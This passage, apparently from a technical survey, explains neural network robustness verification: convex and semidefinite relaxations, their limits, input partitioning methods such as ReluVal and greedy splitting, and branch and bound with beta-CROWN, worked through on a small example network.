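| On attacked images | 0.03 | 4.2% | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| With certified bounds | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| With certified bounds | 0.3 | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

In the first row, the best linear program fails to certify 26.4% of the test images, but at most 13.5% are vulnerable. So at least about 13% of the images are robust, but no triangle-based method can prove it. Weak attacks explain little of the gap, because where the exact solver finished, the attack had missed less than 3% of the test images.

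The barrier matters much less for networks trained with certified bounds. At ε = 0.1, the best linear program is within 3 percentage points of the exact answer, and even the one-line bounds are within 4.

In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest radius they could certify. On MNIST, the smallest successful attack was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius for networks trained normally or on attacked images. For networks trained with certified bounds, the ratio was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all models. These figures come from only ten images per dataset because the linear programs took so long to solve.

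### How the error grows with depth

A real network has one output for each input, but a relaxed network allows a set of them. In *The Cost of Relaxation*, Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026) derived upper and lower bounds on the distance between the true output and the output of a fully relaxed network, in which a linear relaxation replaces every neuron. They found that, at a single input, this distance grows exponentially with the number of layers and linearly with the radius of the ball used to compute l and u.

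In the example network, if both inputs lie between −r and r, then l = −2r and u = 2r for both hidden neurons. At the origin the true output is 0, but the triangles allow each neuron to output r, so the error can reach 2r, which is linear in r.

Suppose we feed h1 + h2 and h1 − h2 into a second pair of ReLUs, feed their outputs into a third pair in the same way, and so on. After ten such layers, the first neuron never exceeds 32, but its interval bound is 178. The ratio between the two grows exponentially with the number of layers.

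Papamichail and colleagues observed the exponential growth in 30 random networks of increasing depth, and the linear growth in networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They also estimated the probability that the relaxed output gives the wrong class. It stayed low for small radii, rose abruptly, and approached 1 when the ball covered half of the input space. (They call convex relaxations "complete, but unsound", which reverses the usual meaning of both words.)

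These results assume that l and u come from interval bound propagation, the loosest of the common methods, and that every neuron is relaxed. A verifier that computes l and u with CROWN starts from narrower triangles, and it doesn't relax neurons that are active or inactive throughout the ball. Its error may therefore grow more slowly, at least on small balls.

### Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs

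The triangle for h1 is loose in the example because it doesn't record which inputs produced z1. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, solve this by leaving z out and bounding h directly in terms of all the neuron's inputs. For h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) on the square, the smallest convex set has two upper faces:

- h1 ≤ 1 + x1
- h1 ≤ 1 + x2

The corresponding upper bounds for h2 are 1 + x1 and 1 − x2. Adding h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives y ≤ 2, which is exact, even though the new relaxation still handles the neurons one at a time. The bound of 3 is therefore the best possible only for relaxations that treat each ReLU as a function of the single number z.

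The general result covers any neuron z = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b whose inputs lie in a box. For each input i, let mi be the end of its range that makes z smaller and Mi the other end. Choose a set I of inputs, put these at mi and all the others at Mi, and call the resulting value of z ℓ(I). If ℓ(I) is not negative, but moving one more input k to mk would make z negative, then

h ≤ Σ wi(xi − mi) + ℓ(I) · (xk − mk)/(Mk − mk),

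where the sum runs over the inputs in I. For h1 in the example, choosing I = {x2} and k = x1 gives ℓ(I) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the inequality is h1 ≤ x2 + 1. Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, these inequalities describe the tightest convex relaxation of one neuron on a box. Its upper limit on h can be lower than the triangle's by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

A neuron with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10³⁰ such inequalities, far too many to write down, but a program needs only a few of them. It first solves the problem with the usual triangles. For each neuron, it can then find the inequality that the solution violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs. It adds these inequalities and solves the problem again. In the example, the solution with h1 = h2 = 1.5 violates both h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2, and adding them lowers the maximum from 3 to 2.

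Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers this way. One adds the inequalities to the linear program, and the other uses them in backward substitution, in place of the triangle's top edge. For each network, they tested both verifiers on the first 1,000 test images, excluding those the network misclassified. The table gives the number of images certified and the average seconds per image. It also includes kPoly, which relaxes small groups of neurons together. The last column gives the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier could certify more.

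| Network and ε | CROWN-type lines | Lines with new inequalities | Triangle program | Program with new inequalities | kPoly | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100, 0.026 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (8.7 s) | 201 (51 s) | 429 (137 s) | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200, 0.015 | 259 (5.6 s) | 392 (57 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.12 | 162 (0.9 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 242 (23 s) | 436 (55 s) | 347 | 746 |
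| MNIST, large convolutional, 0.3 | 652 (7.4 s) | 691 (16 s) | 743 (25 s) | 771 (102 s) | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, 2/255 | 359 (2.8 s) | 390 (15 s) | 373 (38 s) | 398 (105 s) | 399 | 482 |

Backward substitution with the new inequalities certified more images than the triangle program on four of these five networks. The exception was the large convolutional network, the only one of the five trained to make certification easier. On the nine-layer network, backward substitution was also about 50 times as fast as the triangle program.

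The gains are large, but a large gap remains. On the nine-layer network, the strongest method certified 528 images, while the attack failed on 911. Some of the other 383 may have counterexamples that the attack missed.

### Relaxing neurons in groups

Relaxing several neurons at once can also produce a joint constraint such as h1 + h2 ≤ 2. kPoly does this with k-ReLU, a relaxation that Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019. k-ReLU takes up to k undecided neurons from the same layer and computes constraints that connect all their z and h values.

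This helps only if the relaxation accounts for how the z values limit one another. If it used only the separate ranges, −2 to 2 for both z1 and z2, it would allow z1 = z2 = 2, and the smallest convex set containing both neurons would be just the two triangles, with no added constraint linking them. The bound would remain 3. The bound improves because |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which forces h1 + h2 ≤ 2.

*PRIMA* (2021) finds such limits by bounding every combination of the group's z values with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. For two neurons, these are upper and lower limits on z1, z2, z1 + z2 and z1 − z2. In the example, these eight limits describe the possible pairs (z1, z2) exactly. PRIMA then computes constraints on each group's outputs and combines them across groups. It supports sigmoid and tanh neurons as well as ReLUs.

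A group of k neurons needs 3ᵏ − 1 limits on its z values, which is 26 for three neurons and 59,048 for ten. Finding the exact convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains all the real activations) is usually intractable even for one layer. According to *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (2024), such methods therefore use small groups and simplified descriptions of the possible z values.

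In the table, kPoly certified more images than the triangle program on four of the five networks, including the nine-layer one, where it certified 506 compared with 307. Its developers reported average times of 40 seconds to 8 minutes per image, on different hardware. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' linear program certified more images than kPoly on three of the five networks. They suggest combining the two sets of inequalities, because theirs connect a neuron to its own inputs, while kPoly's connect neurons in the same layer.

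### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed a different relaxation in 2018. It rewrites h = max(0, z) as three conditions: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The last condition makes h equal to either 0 or z, but it contains products of variables, which a linear program can't handle. Their method treats each product, such as h1·x2, as a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix. The conditions are then linear in the matrix entries.

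In a real network, the matrix entries must be products of the variables' actual values. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning that the square of any linear combination of the variables, computed from the matrix, is non-negative. Optimisation problems with this condition are called semidefinite programs, and solvers can handle them in polynomial time.

We can work out what this gives for the example network. The conditions on the two neurons are h1² = h1(x1 + x2) and h2² = h2(x1 − x2). Adding them and rearranging gives

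(y − x1)² + (h1 − h2 − x2)² = x1² + x2² ≤ 2.

The second square can't be negative, so (y − x1)² ≤ 2 and y ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This is the best bound the standard semidefinite relaxation can give here. It is tighter than the bound of 3 from the triangle relaxation but still above the true maximum of 2.

On other networks the triangles can be tighter, and Salman and colleagues give the example of a layer with a single neuron. They also note that the semidefinite relaxation works only for ReLUs, and that it is unclear how to extend it to other nonlinear operations, such as taking the maximum of several neurons.

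The number of matrix entries grows with the square of the number of neurons, so a network with 10,000 neurons needs about 50 million distinct entries. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) report in *(DNN)^2* that each step of a standard solver takes computation proportional to the cube of the matrix's side length.

That paper studies a tighter version, the doubly non-negative relaxation. Since h and h − z are never negative, the product of any two of their entries can't be negative, and this relaxation adds that condition. The standard relaxation omits it for most products. In the matrix that gives 2.41 for the example, the value of (h1 − z1)(h2 − z2) is about −0.21. The new condition excludes this matrix, so the bound falls below 2.41.

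The researchers also reduced the computation by writing the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, so the solver works with 2n numbers instead of about n²/2. This form makes the matrix positive semidefinite automatically, but the problem is no longer convex, and the solver may stop at a local optimum that isn't the global one. The value there isn't a valid bound, because the true optimum may lie beyond it. A second program therefore has to prove that the solution is globally optimal.

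Zhang, Papalia and colleagues tested this on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. The bound matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. In further tests on wider and deeper networks, the doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances. The faster solver found its optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture, and the second program never accepted a solution that wasn't optimal.

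All these networks were tiny and untrained. Proving optimality still requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the complete method doesn't yet scale. In a timing test, the standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. The researchers don't establish whether the relaxation is often exact for larger, trained networks.

### Limits of joint relaxation and two ways around them

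With unlimited computing time, a verifier could relax all the neurons of a layer together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that such a verifier would still be incomplete, even if it computed the exact convex hull for every layer. For any input set with flat sides and any number T, they construct a network on which the verifier's lower bound is at least T below the true minimum.

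A small change to the example network shows why. Restrict x1 to the range from −1 to 0, so that the two hidden neurons can never be active together. The possible pairs (h1, h2) now form an L, with one arm from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Then replace the output with

y = |h1 − ½| + |h2 − ½|,

which takes four more ReLUs, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). One of h1 and h2 is always 0, so y is always at least ½.

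The convex hull of the L is a triangle that includes the point (½, ½), halfway between the tips of the two arms, where y is 0. The next layer's constraints can't exclude this point, because they only relate that layer's outputs to its inputs. Such a method can therefore prove a lower bound of at most 0, although the true minimum is ½. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 would increase the error from ½ to 500.

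Relaxing several layers together doesn't solve the problem either, unless the method covers the whole network at once. Suppose it takes the exact convex hull of any 90% of the layers. One can separate the two halves of a network like the one above with many layers that copy their inputs. The network still computes the same function, but no group of layers that the method can handle contains parts of both halves. Mao and colleagues proved this for every fraction below 100% and extended the result to activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. They therefore call the barrier universal. The result shows that each such method gives loose bounds for some networks, but it doesn't establish how large the error is on a typical one.

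They also found two ways to get exact bounds. The first is to rewrite the network. For every ReLU network and every input set with flat sides, another ReLU network computes the same function and makes the layer-by-layer method exact. Its added neurons carry copies of the inputs through the hidden layers, so that the constraints on the last layer can include these copies.

A simple case is the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1, written as

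max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The triangle gives ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, which bounds the output above by 1.5. But the network also passes x2 forward, so a relaxation that includes x2 can use the limit ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. This bounds the output, ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, by 1, its exact maximum.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that relaxations treating each ReLU separately, such as the triangle relaxation, can't be exact for every increasing, convex, piecewise linear function of several inputs, however one builds the networks. Mao and colleagues report that even the maximum of two inputs is a counterexample.

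The rewriting theorem doesn't provide a practical verifier. The number of added neurons is polynomial, but computing the exact convex hull of each layer may still be intractable.

The second way to tighten the bounds is to divide the input set into pieces. The layer-by-layer method is exact if each piece is convex with flat sides and keeps that form as it passes through the layers. In the modified example, one cut along x2 = 0 is enough. h2 is always 0 on one side and h1 is always 0 on the other, so each piece produces only one arm of the L. Each arm is convex, so the method finds the true minimum of ½ on both pieces.

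The number of pieces a search needs depends on the relaxation. Mao and colleagues compare this number with the number of activation patterns, the combinations of active and inactive neurons that occur in the input set. They show that, in the worst case, a search that relaxes neurons one at a time needs at least as many pieces as there are patterns, while one that relaxes them jointly never needs more than that.

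Interval bounds may never become exact, however many times the input set is split. For the maximum of two inputs, written as x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), some piece contains a small box at the corner (1, 1), where x1 ranges from some p < 1 up to 1. The interval upper bound on this box is 1 + (1 − p), which is more than the true maximum of 1 even when the box is very small.

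## Dividing the set of inputs into smaller cells

A single cut along x2 = 0 made the bound exact in the modified example, but only for a method that computes the exact convex hull of every layer. Verifiers that divide the input set usually use a method that needs much less computation, such as intervals or one line above and one below each neuron. They bound the output separately on each cell, then take the largest upper bound and the smallest lower bound over all the cells.

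Dividing the input set into cells is sound because every input lies in at least one cell, and that cell's bounds cover its output. The cells must leave no gaps in the input set, but they may overlap and extend beyond it, so a grid of boxes can cover a round ball.

### Why smaller cells give tighter bounds

In a smaller cell, each neuron's z has a narrower range, so the triangles of the undecided neurons shrink and some neurons are no longer undecided. Both effects appear when we cut the example's square at x1 = 0 and then at x2 = 0, and compute the bounds with Fast-Lin's lines. The table shows a cell with the highest upper bound at each stage.

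| Number of cells | Cell | Range of x1 + x2 | Range of x1 − x2 | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole square | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | x1 + 2 ≤ 3 |
| 2 | x1 from 0 to 1 | [−1, 2] | [−1, 2] | 4/3 · (x1 + 1) ≤ 8/3 |
| 4 | x1 and x2 from 0 to 1 | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] | 3/2 · x1 + 1/2 · x2 + 1/2 ≤ 5/2 |

With two cells, both neurons are still undecided, but each upper line exceeds the ReLU by at most 2/3 instead of 1. With four cells, x1 + x2 can't be negative in the cell shown, so h1 equals x1 + x2 exactly and only h2 needs an upper line.

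Further cuts keep tightening the bound. A grid of k × k cells gives a bound of 2 + 1/k for any even k, so 16 cells give 2.25 and 64 give 2.125. The bound never reaches 2, however, because with cuts parallel to the axes, the cell in the corner at (1, 1) always contains part of the diagonal x1 = x2, where the second neuron switches on or off.

Interval bounds also converge to the true range as the cells shrink. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, prove that the interval result is wider than the true range by at most a constant times the width of the cell. For a ReLU network, the constant is the product of the norms of the weight matrices. In the example, the constant is 4 and the square has width 2, so by the theorem the excess is at most 8. The actual excess is 2.

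Cutting a cell doesn't always improve the bound immediately. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra et al., 2019) shows that with the full linear program, the output sets of the two halves always lie inside the output set of the whole. CROWN has no such guarantee because it chooses its lower slopes by a rule. For a single ReLU with input z between −2 and 1.9, CROWN uses a slope of 0 and gets the exact lower bound of 0. After a cut in the middle, the upper half runs from −0.05 to 1.9, the rule switches to a slope of 1, and the bound drops to −0.05. A verifier can avoid this by also keeping the bound from the uncut cell.

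### Uniform grids

The simplest strategy is to cut the input set into equal boxes. In *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) run the network once at the centre of each box. They then compute, layer by layer, how far the output can move if each input changes by at most half the box's width. Their method works for any activation function that never decreases. The property being checked is false if the output at any centre violates it, and true if every box's output set satisfies it. Otherwise the result is "uncertain", and the user can try a finer grid.

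They tested this on a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its two joints. The training data covered angles from 75° to 105°, but the safety requirement applied from 60° to 120°. With δ = 0.05 radians, the result was "uncertain", and they then tried 5,000 random inputs and found no violation. With δ = 0.02, which gives about six times as many cells, the method proved the network safe.

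A cell can be wider along some inputs than others. *Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models* (2018) lets the user choose how many pieces to divide each input's range into, but the user then has to know which ranges are worth dividing.

### Choosing which input to cut

The example shows how much this choice can matter. The interval bound on the whole square is 4, and no number of cuts along x1 will lower it, because the rightmost cell always contains the points (1, 1) and (1, −1), where h1 and h2 reach their separate maxima of 2.

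A cut at x2 = 0 puts these two points in different cells. On the upper half, h1 is still at most 2, but h2 is now at most 1 because x1 − x2 is at most 1. On the lower half, the limits on h1 and h2 are swapped, so the bound falls to 3 overall. Dividing the inputs into four strips along x2 lowers it to 2.5.

The best cut also depends on the bounding method and on the quantity being bounded. Fast-Lin's upper bound falls to 8/3 whichever input we cut. Its lower bound rises from −1 to −2/3 if we cut x1, but stays at −1 if we cut x2.

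*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents ReluVal, a verifier that uses gradients to choose which input to split. For each input, ReluVal computes an upper limit on how steeply the output can change with that input anywhere in the cell, and multiplies this limit by the cell's width along that input. This product is called the smear value, and ReluVal halves the cell along the input with the largest one.

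ReluVal computes interval bounds and keeps an exact formula for each neuron as long as the neurons are decided. An undecided neuron gets a lower bound of 0 and often a constant upper bound, so the example's output bound is again 4. The slope of y is at most 2 in x1 and at most 1 in x2, so x1 has the larger smear value. ReluVal therefore cuts x1, which doesn't help.

A second rule in ReluVal solves the problem in this case. If the output never decreases or never increases as some input grows, its extreme values occur at the two ends of that input's range, so the verifier can replace the range with its two endpoints. In the example, y never decreases as x1 grows, so its maximum occurs at x1 = 1. The two neurons are then 1 + x2 and 1 − x2, both always active, and their sum is exactly 2 without any cuts.

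Rubies-Royo and colleagues criticise smear values for a more general reason. The limit on the slope may be very loose, and even if the network reaches it, this may happen only in a tiny part of the cell. They argue that the choice of cut should depend on the undecided neurons, because these neurons cause the looseness.

Rubies-Royo and colleagues use shadow prices, which measure how much the optimum of a linear program changes when one of its constraints moves slightly. The verifier already solves linear programs to find each neuron's l and u, and most solvers return the shadow prices with the solution. For x1 + x2 in the example, moving the edge x1 ≤ 1 inwards by 0.1 lowers u by 0.1. In deeper layers, moving an edge also changes the triangles of earlier neurons, so the method carries these rates forward from layer to layer. It then estimates how much each possible cut would narrow the ranges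 of the undecided neurons. They report that the method needed considerably fewer cells and less time than gradient-based splitting on the ACAS Xu networks.

Wang and colleagues had already tested ReluVal on 15 properties of these networks, which have only five inputs, and compared its times with those of Reluplex. ReluVal was 200 times as fast on average, partly because it can bound different cells on different processors at the same time. It took about 4 hours to check one property that Reluplex had not finished after more than 5 days, but both needed about 33 hours for another.

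Using smear values to choose which input to cut, rather than following a fixed order, reduced the average depth of ReluVal's search by 11% and its running time by up to 96%. A small reduction in depth can save a lot of time because each further level of cuts can double the number of cells.

Smaller cells also help to find counterexamples, since ReluVal runs the network at the midpoint of each unsettled cell. It found a counterexample in all 40 ACAS Xu problems that had one, while a strong gradient-based attack with 50 random starting points found one in 24.

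### Letting samples decide where to stop

ReluVal checks a fixed specification, so it can stop splitting a cell once it has proved that the specification holds there. A method that seeks the tightest possible range of outputs has no specification to check, so it needs another way to decide when a cell is small enough. In 2020, Xiang and colleagues used sampled outputs for this, in a method called simulation-guided splitting.

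The algorithm runs the network on random inputs and finds the smallest box that contains their outputs. It then computes interval bounds on the outputs for the whole input set, which is the first cell. If a cell's output bounds lie inside the sampled box, the algorithm stops dividing that cell, because the final box must contain the sampled box anyway and tighter bounds on the cell couldn't shrink it. Otherwise it halves the cell and bounds the outputs of both halves. It stops when the cells reach a minimum width set by the user.

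The samples affect only where the algorithm splits the cells. The final range comes from proven bounds on cells that cover the whole input set, so a poor sample can slow the algorithm but can't make the result wrong.

On the robot arm, the algorithm used 1,000 samples and computed the output range with 397 cells in 0.14 seconds. A uniform grid with the same minimum cell width gave the same range but needed 16,384 cells and 4.4 seconds.

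In the example, suppose that only the upper bound matters and that one of the samples lies on the edge x1 = 1, so the highest sampled output is 2. Starting from four cells with Fast-Lin's lines, we quarter only the cells whose bound is above 2. After each round, only the two right-hand corner cells still have bounds above 2. Three rounds give 22 cells and a bound of 2.0625. A uniform grid needs 256 cells to reach the same bound because it also splits the cells whose bounds are already 2 or lower.

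### Greedy and adaptive splitting

Simulation-guided splitting always takes the most recently added of the remaining cells, even if another cell's bounds extend much further beyond the samples. *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) changes this order and separates the splitting strategy from the bounding method, so that the same algorithm can use intervals, Fast-Lin, CROWN or a semidefinite relaxation.

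Their greedy algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the network on random inputs and draw the target shape, such as a box, around the outputs.
2. Bound the output on the whole input set, which is the first cell on the list.
3. Take the cell whose output bounds extend furthest beyond the target shape.
4. If even this cell's bounds lie inside the shape, stop, because the same is true of all the others.
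5. Otherwise halve the cell, bound both halves, add them to the list and return to step 3.
6. When the time or the number of bound computations runs out, return the union of all the cells' output bounds.

The target shape depends on the application. An agent that picks the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value needs only lower bounds, so splitting a cell just to tighten its upper bound would waste computation. A user who wants to keep a robot arm away from obstacles may need the convex hull of the arm's possible positions, which can be much smaller than the box around them. The greedy algorithm measures how far each cell extends beyond the chosen shape, so it concentrates its cuts where they affect that shape.

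In the example, the real pairs (h1, h2) of hidden neuron values form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the box around it is a square with side 2. On the cell with x1 from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −0.5 to 0.5, interval arithmetic gives both neurons an upper bound of 1.5. The point (1.5, 1.5) lies inside the box but outside the triangle. If the samples reach the corners of the triangle, the algorithm therefore leaves this cell as it is when the target is a box, but cuts it further when the target is the convex hull.

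The adaptive version tries to avoid spending any cuts on the part of the input set that produces outputs near the middle of the range:

1. Among the samples, find the input whose output is closest to the middle of the sampled outputs.
2. Grow a box around that input by a fixed step at a time, and compute its output bounds after each step.
3. When the bounds first extend beyond the sampled outputs, undo the last step.
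4. Cut the rest of the input set into rectangles and pass them to the greedy algorithm.

The box from step 3 needs no further cuts because its output bounds already lie inside the sampled range. With two inputs, the region around it can be divided into at most four rectangles. Everett and colleagues give the procedure only for two inputs and leave higher dimensions to future work. With n inputs, 2n boxes are enough to cover what remains after removing a box from a larger one, so this step should extend fairly easily.

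### How much the greedy method gains

Everett and colleagues first compared the algorithms on a random ReLU network with two inputs, 50 hidden neurons and two outputs. Each algorithm had two seconds to bound the convex hull of the outputs. They measured error as the bound's extra area divided by the hull's true area, which they estimated by exhaustive sampling. The greedy algorithm with CROWN used 280 cells and the adaptive one used 275, and both had an error of 1.8%. This was at least 79% lower than the error of simulation-guided splitting with CROWN, and at least 95% lower than that of the original version with intervals.

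On the robot arm, again with two seconds, the adaptive algorithm with CROWN had a 96% lower error than simulation-guided splitting with intervals. Changing only the splitting strategy reduced the error by 80%. Replacing intervals with CROWN then reduced the remaining error fivefold, from 20% of the original error to 4%.

Both comparisons measure the convex hull, but simulation-guided splitting is designed for a box, which may explain some of the greedy algorithm's advantage. A larger experiment by Everett and colleagues supports this explanation for one of the networks. They gave each algorithm up to 100 bound computations and averaged the error over ten random networks of each type. The errors below are for CROWN.

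| Network | Target | No cuts | Simulation-guided | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 | lower bounds | 0.215 | 0.0013 | 0.0035 |
| 2 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 | box | 3.29 | 0.012 | 0.053 |
| 2 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 | convex hull | 1.55 | 0.109 | 0.067 |
| 2 inputs, many layers of 100 | lower bounds | 0.896 | 0.00016 | 0.00005 |
| 2 inputs, many layers of 100 | box | 242,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
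| 2 inputs, many layers of 100 | convex hull | 574 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 4 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 | lower bounds | 4.51 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 4 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 | box | 4 × 10⁹ | 817 | 552 |

On the smallest network, the greedy algorithm's error was 2.6 times that of simulation-guided splitting for lower bounds and 4.3 times for the box. The greedy algorithm did better only on the convex hull, and the pattern was the same with Fast-Lin. With intervals, the greedy algorithm had the lower error for every network and target tested.

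The paper doesn't discuss the cases where the greedy algorithm did worse. One possible reason is that the cell with the worst bound isn't always the one whose bound improves most when split. In the example with intervals, halving the worst cell along x1 leaves its bound at 4, so a greedy algorithm could spend several computations there without improving the bound.

In most of these cases, cutting the input set at all matters more than the choice between the two strategies. On the deep network, the box from CROWN had an error of 242,000 without cuts and 0.2 or less after 100 computations. The bounding method also matters a great deal. With intervals instead of CROWN, the greedy algorithm's box for the same network still had an error of 267 million.

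The errors in the last row look very large because this network has ten outputs. If the error is the extra volume of a ten-dimensional box, just as it is the extra area in two dimensions, an error of 552 means that each side is on average about 1.9 times as long as it should be.

### The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs

Cuts help less when there are more inputs. With a hundred CROWN computations, simulation-guided splitting reduced the error of the lower bounds by a factor of 160 on the small two-input network. On the four-input network, the better of the two algorithms reduced it only by a factor of nine.

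A grid with k pieces along each of n inputs has kⁿ cells. With ten pieces each, two inputs give 100 cells, five give 100,000 and 20 give 10²⁰. Halving the cell width takes 4 times as many cells with two inputs and 32 times as many with five. Wang and colleagues prove that splitting every input into N pieces divides the upper bound on the interval error by N, but this takes Nⁿ cells. Their formula, read literally, joins only the N cells along the diagonal of the box, which don't cover the whole box.

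Adaptive algorithms can avoid many of these cells, but only if most of the input set or most of the inputs don't matter. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of ten separate copies of the example, with 20 inputs in total. Fast-Lin bounds the sum by 30, although its true maximum is 20. Lowering one copy's bound from 3 to 5/2 took four cells, so a grid that does this for all ten copies at once has 4¹⁰ cells, about a million. Someone who knew that the copies were independent could bound them one at a time with 40 cells, but trained networks rarely separate into independent parts.

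Cutting every input even once is infeasible for images. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so halving the range of each would produce about 10²³⁶ cells. ReluVal still certified 956 of 1,000 MNIST images against changes of one brightness level per pixel, on a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. It could have cut only a few of the pixels, so most of these proofs probably relied on bounds that were already tight for such small changes. It certified 721 images at two brightness levels, and at larger changes the number fell quickly towards zero while timeouts became more common.

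The number of cells needed depends on how many inputs are uncertain, because an input that is known exactly needs no cuts. The robot arm has two uncertain angles. ACAS Xu has five inputs, but some properties fix two of them, the speeds, at single values. Everett and colleagues also studied a navigation network with 11 inputs, of which only the other vehicle's position is uncertain. An uncertain input also needs no cuts if the output always moves in one direction as that input increases, because the input's endpoints are then enough to bound the output.

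Partitioning is most useful for controllers with a few sensors and large errors. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) makes the same point and partitions a closed-loop system's set of starting states. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) also chooses when to partition during the computation.

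## Splitting on individual neurons: branch and bound

An image has too many pixels for a verifier to divide its input set into cells, but the verifier can split the problem on undecided neurons instead. Each split creates one subproblem with z ≤ 0, where the neuron outputs 0, and one with z ≥ 0, where it outputs z. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the ReLU is linear in both cases, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it. Splitting on a neuron therefore removes its triangle, while cutting the input set often only shrinks it.

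Branch and bound repeats such splits until it has an answer:

1. Bound the output over the whole input set. If the bound proves the claim, stop.
2. Otherwise choose an undecided neuron and split the problem into the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0.
3. Bound the output in each case.
4. Discard any case whose bound proves the claim.
5. In the remaining cases, run the real network at the input where the bound is worst. If the output violates the claim, stop, because the claim is false.
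6. Take one of the remaining cases and return to step 2. If none remain, the claim is true.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats the bounding method and the rule for choosing which neuron to split as parts of this algorithm that can each be replaced. Most of the progress since 2018 has come from improving these two parts.

### Three cases for the example

In the example network, let z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. The table shows the search, which uses the same upper lines as before.

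| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value on the square |
|---|---|---|
| no split | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 1/2 · x1 − 1/2 · x2 + 1 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 3/2 · x1 + 1/2 · x2 + 1 | 3 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2 · x1 | 2 |

The case z1 ≤ 0 needs no further splitting. The case z1 ≥ 0 still has a bound of 3, so the search splits it on z2, and each half then has a bound of 2. Together, the three final cases prove the exact bound y ≤ 2. A grid of input cells never reached 2 because its corner cell always contained part of the diagonal x1 = x2, whereas the split on z2 cuts exactly along that diagonal.

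Checking every combination of active and inactive neurons takes four cases, so the search saved only one. The saving can be much larger in a bigger network. If 100 neurons are undecided and the search settles a case after ten splits, it skips checking the 2⁹⁰ combinations of the remaining 90 neurons in that case.

The number of splits also depends on the claim. Proving y ≤ 3.5 requires no splits, while proving y ≤ 2.5 requires the same three cases as proving y ≤ 2. A claim that is only just true generally needs more splits than one with a wide margin.

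For a ReLU network, the search always ends because a case with no undecided neurons is a linear program, but the search may have to go through exponentially many cases. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that verifiers recompute the neurons' limits after each split to slow the growth of the search tree. Tighter limits can decide more neurons, which then don't need to be split.

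### How β-CROWN uses the split conditions

A split makes one neuron linear and also restricts the inputs. The upper bounds in the table didn't need that restriction, but a lower bound may need it. In the last case, y equals 2·x1, whose minimum over the whole square is −2, at x1 = −1. No input with x1 = −1 satisfies both z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0. The true minimum in this case is 0, which α-CROWN gave as its lower bound without any split. A method that ignores the conditions can therefore get a worse bound after splitting than before.

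A linear programming solver can include the conditions as constraints, but it is slow. β-CROWN, published in 2021, builds them into the backward substitution. It gives each condition a multiplier β that must not be negative. Since z1 and z2 are at least 0 in this case, subtracting β1·z1 and β2·z2 can only lower the expression, so

y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·z1 − β2·z2 = (2 − β1 − β2)·x1 + (β2 − β1)·x2.

With both multipliers at 0, the minimum over the square is −2. It rises to −1 when both are ½ and to 0, the exact answer, when both are 1. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the program can adjust them step by step together with the slopes α and stop at any time. The multipliers play the same role as the weights in the dual linear program, but they belong to the split conditions rather than the triangles' edges.

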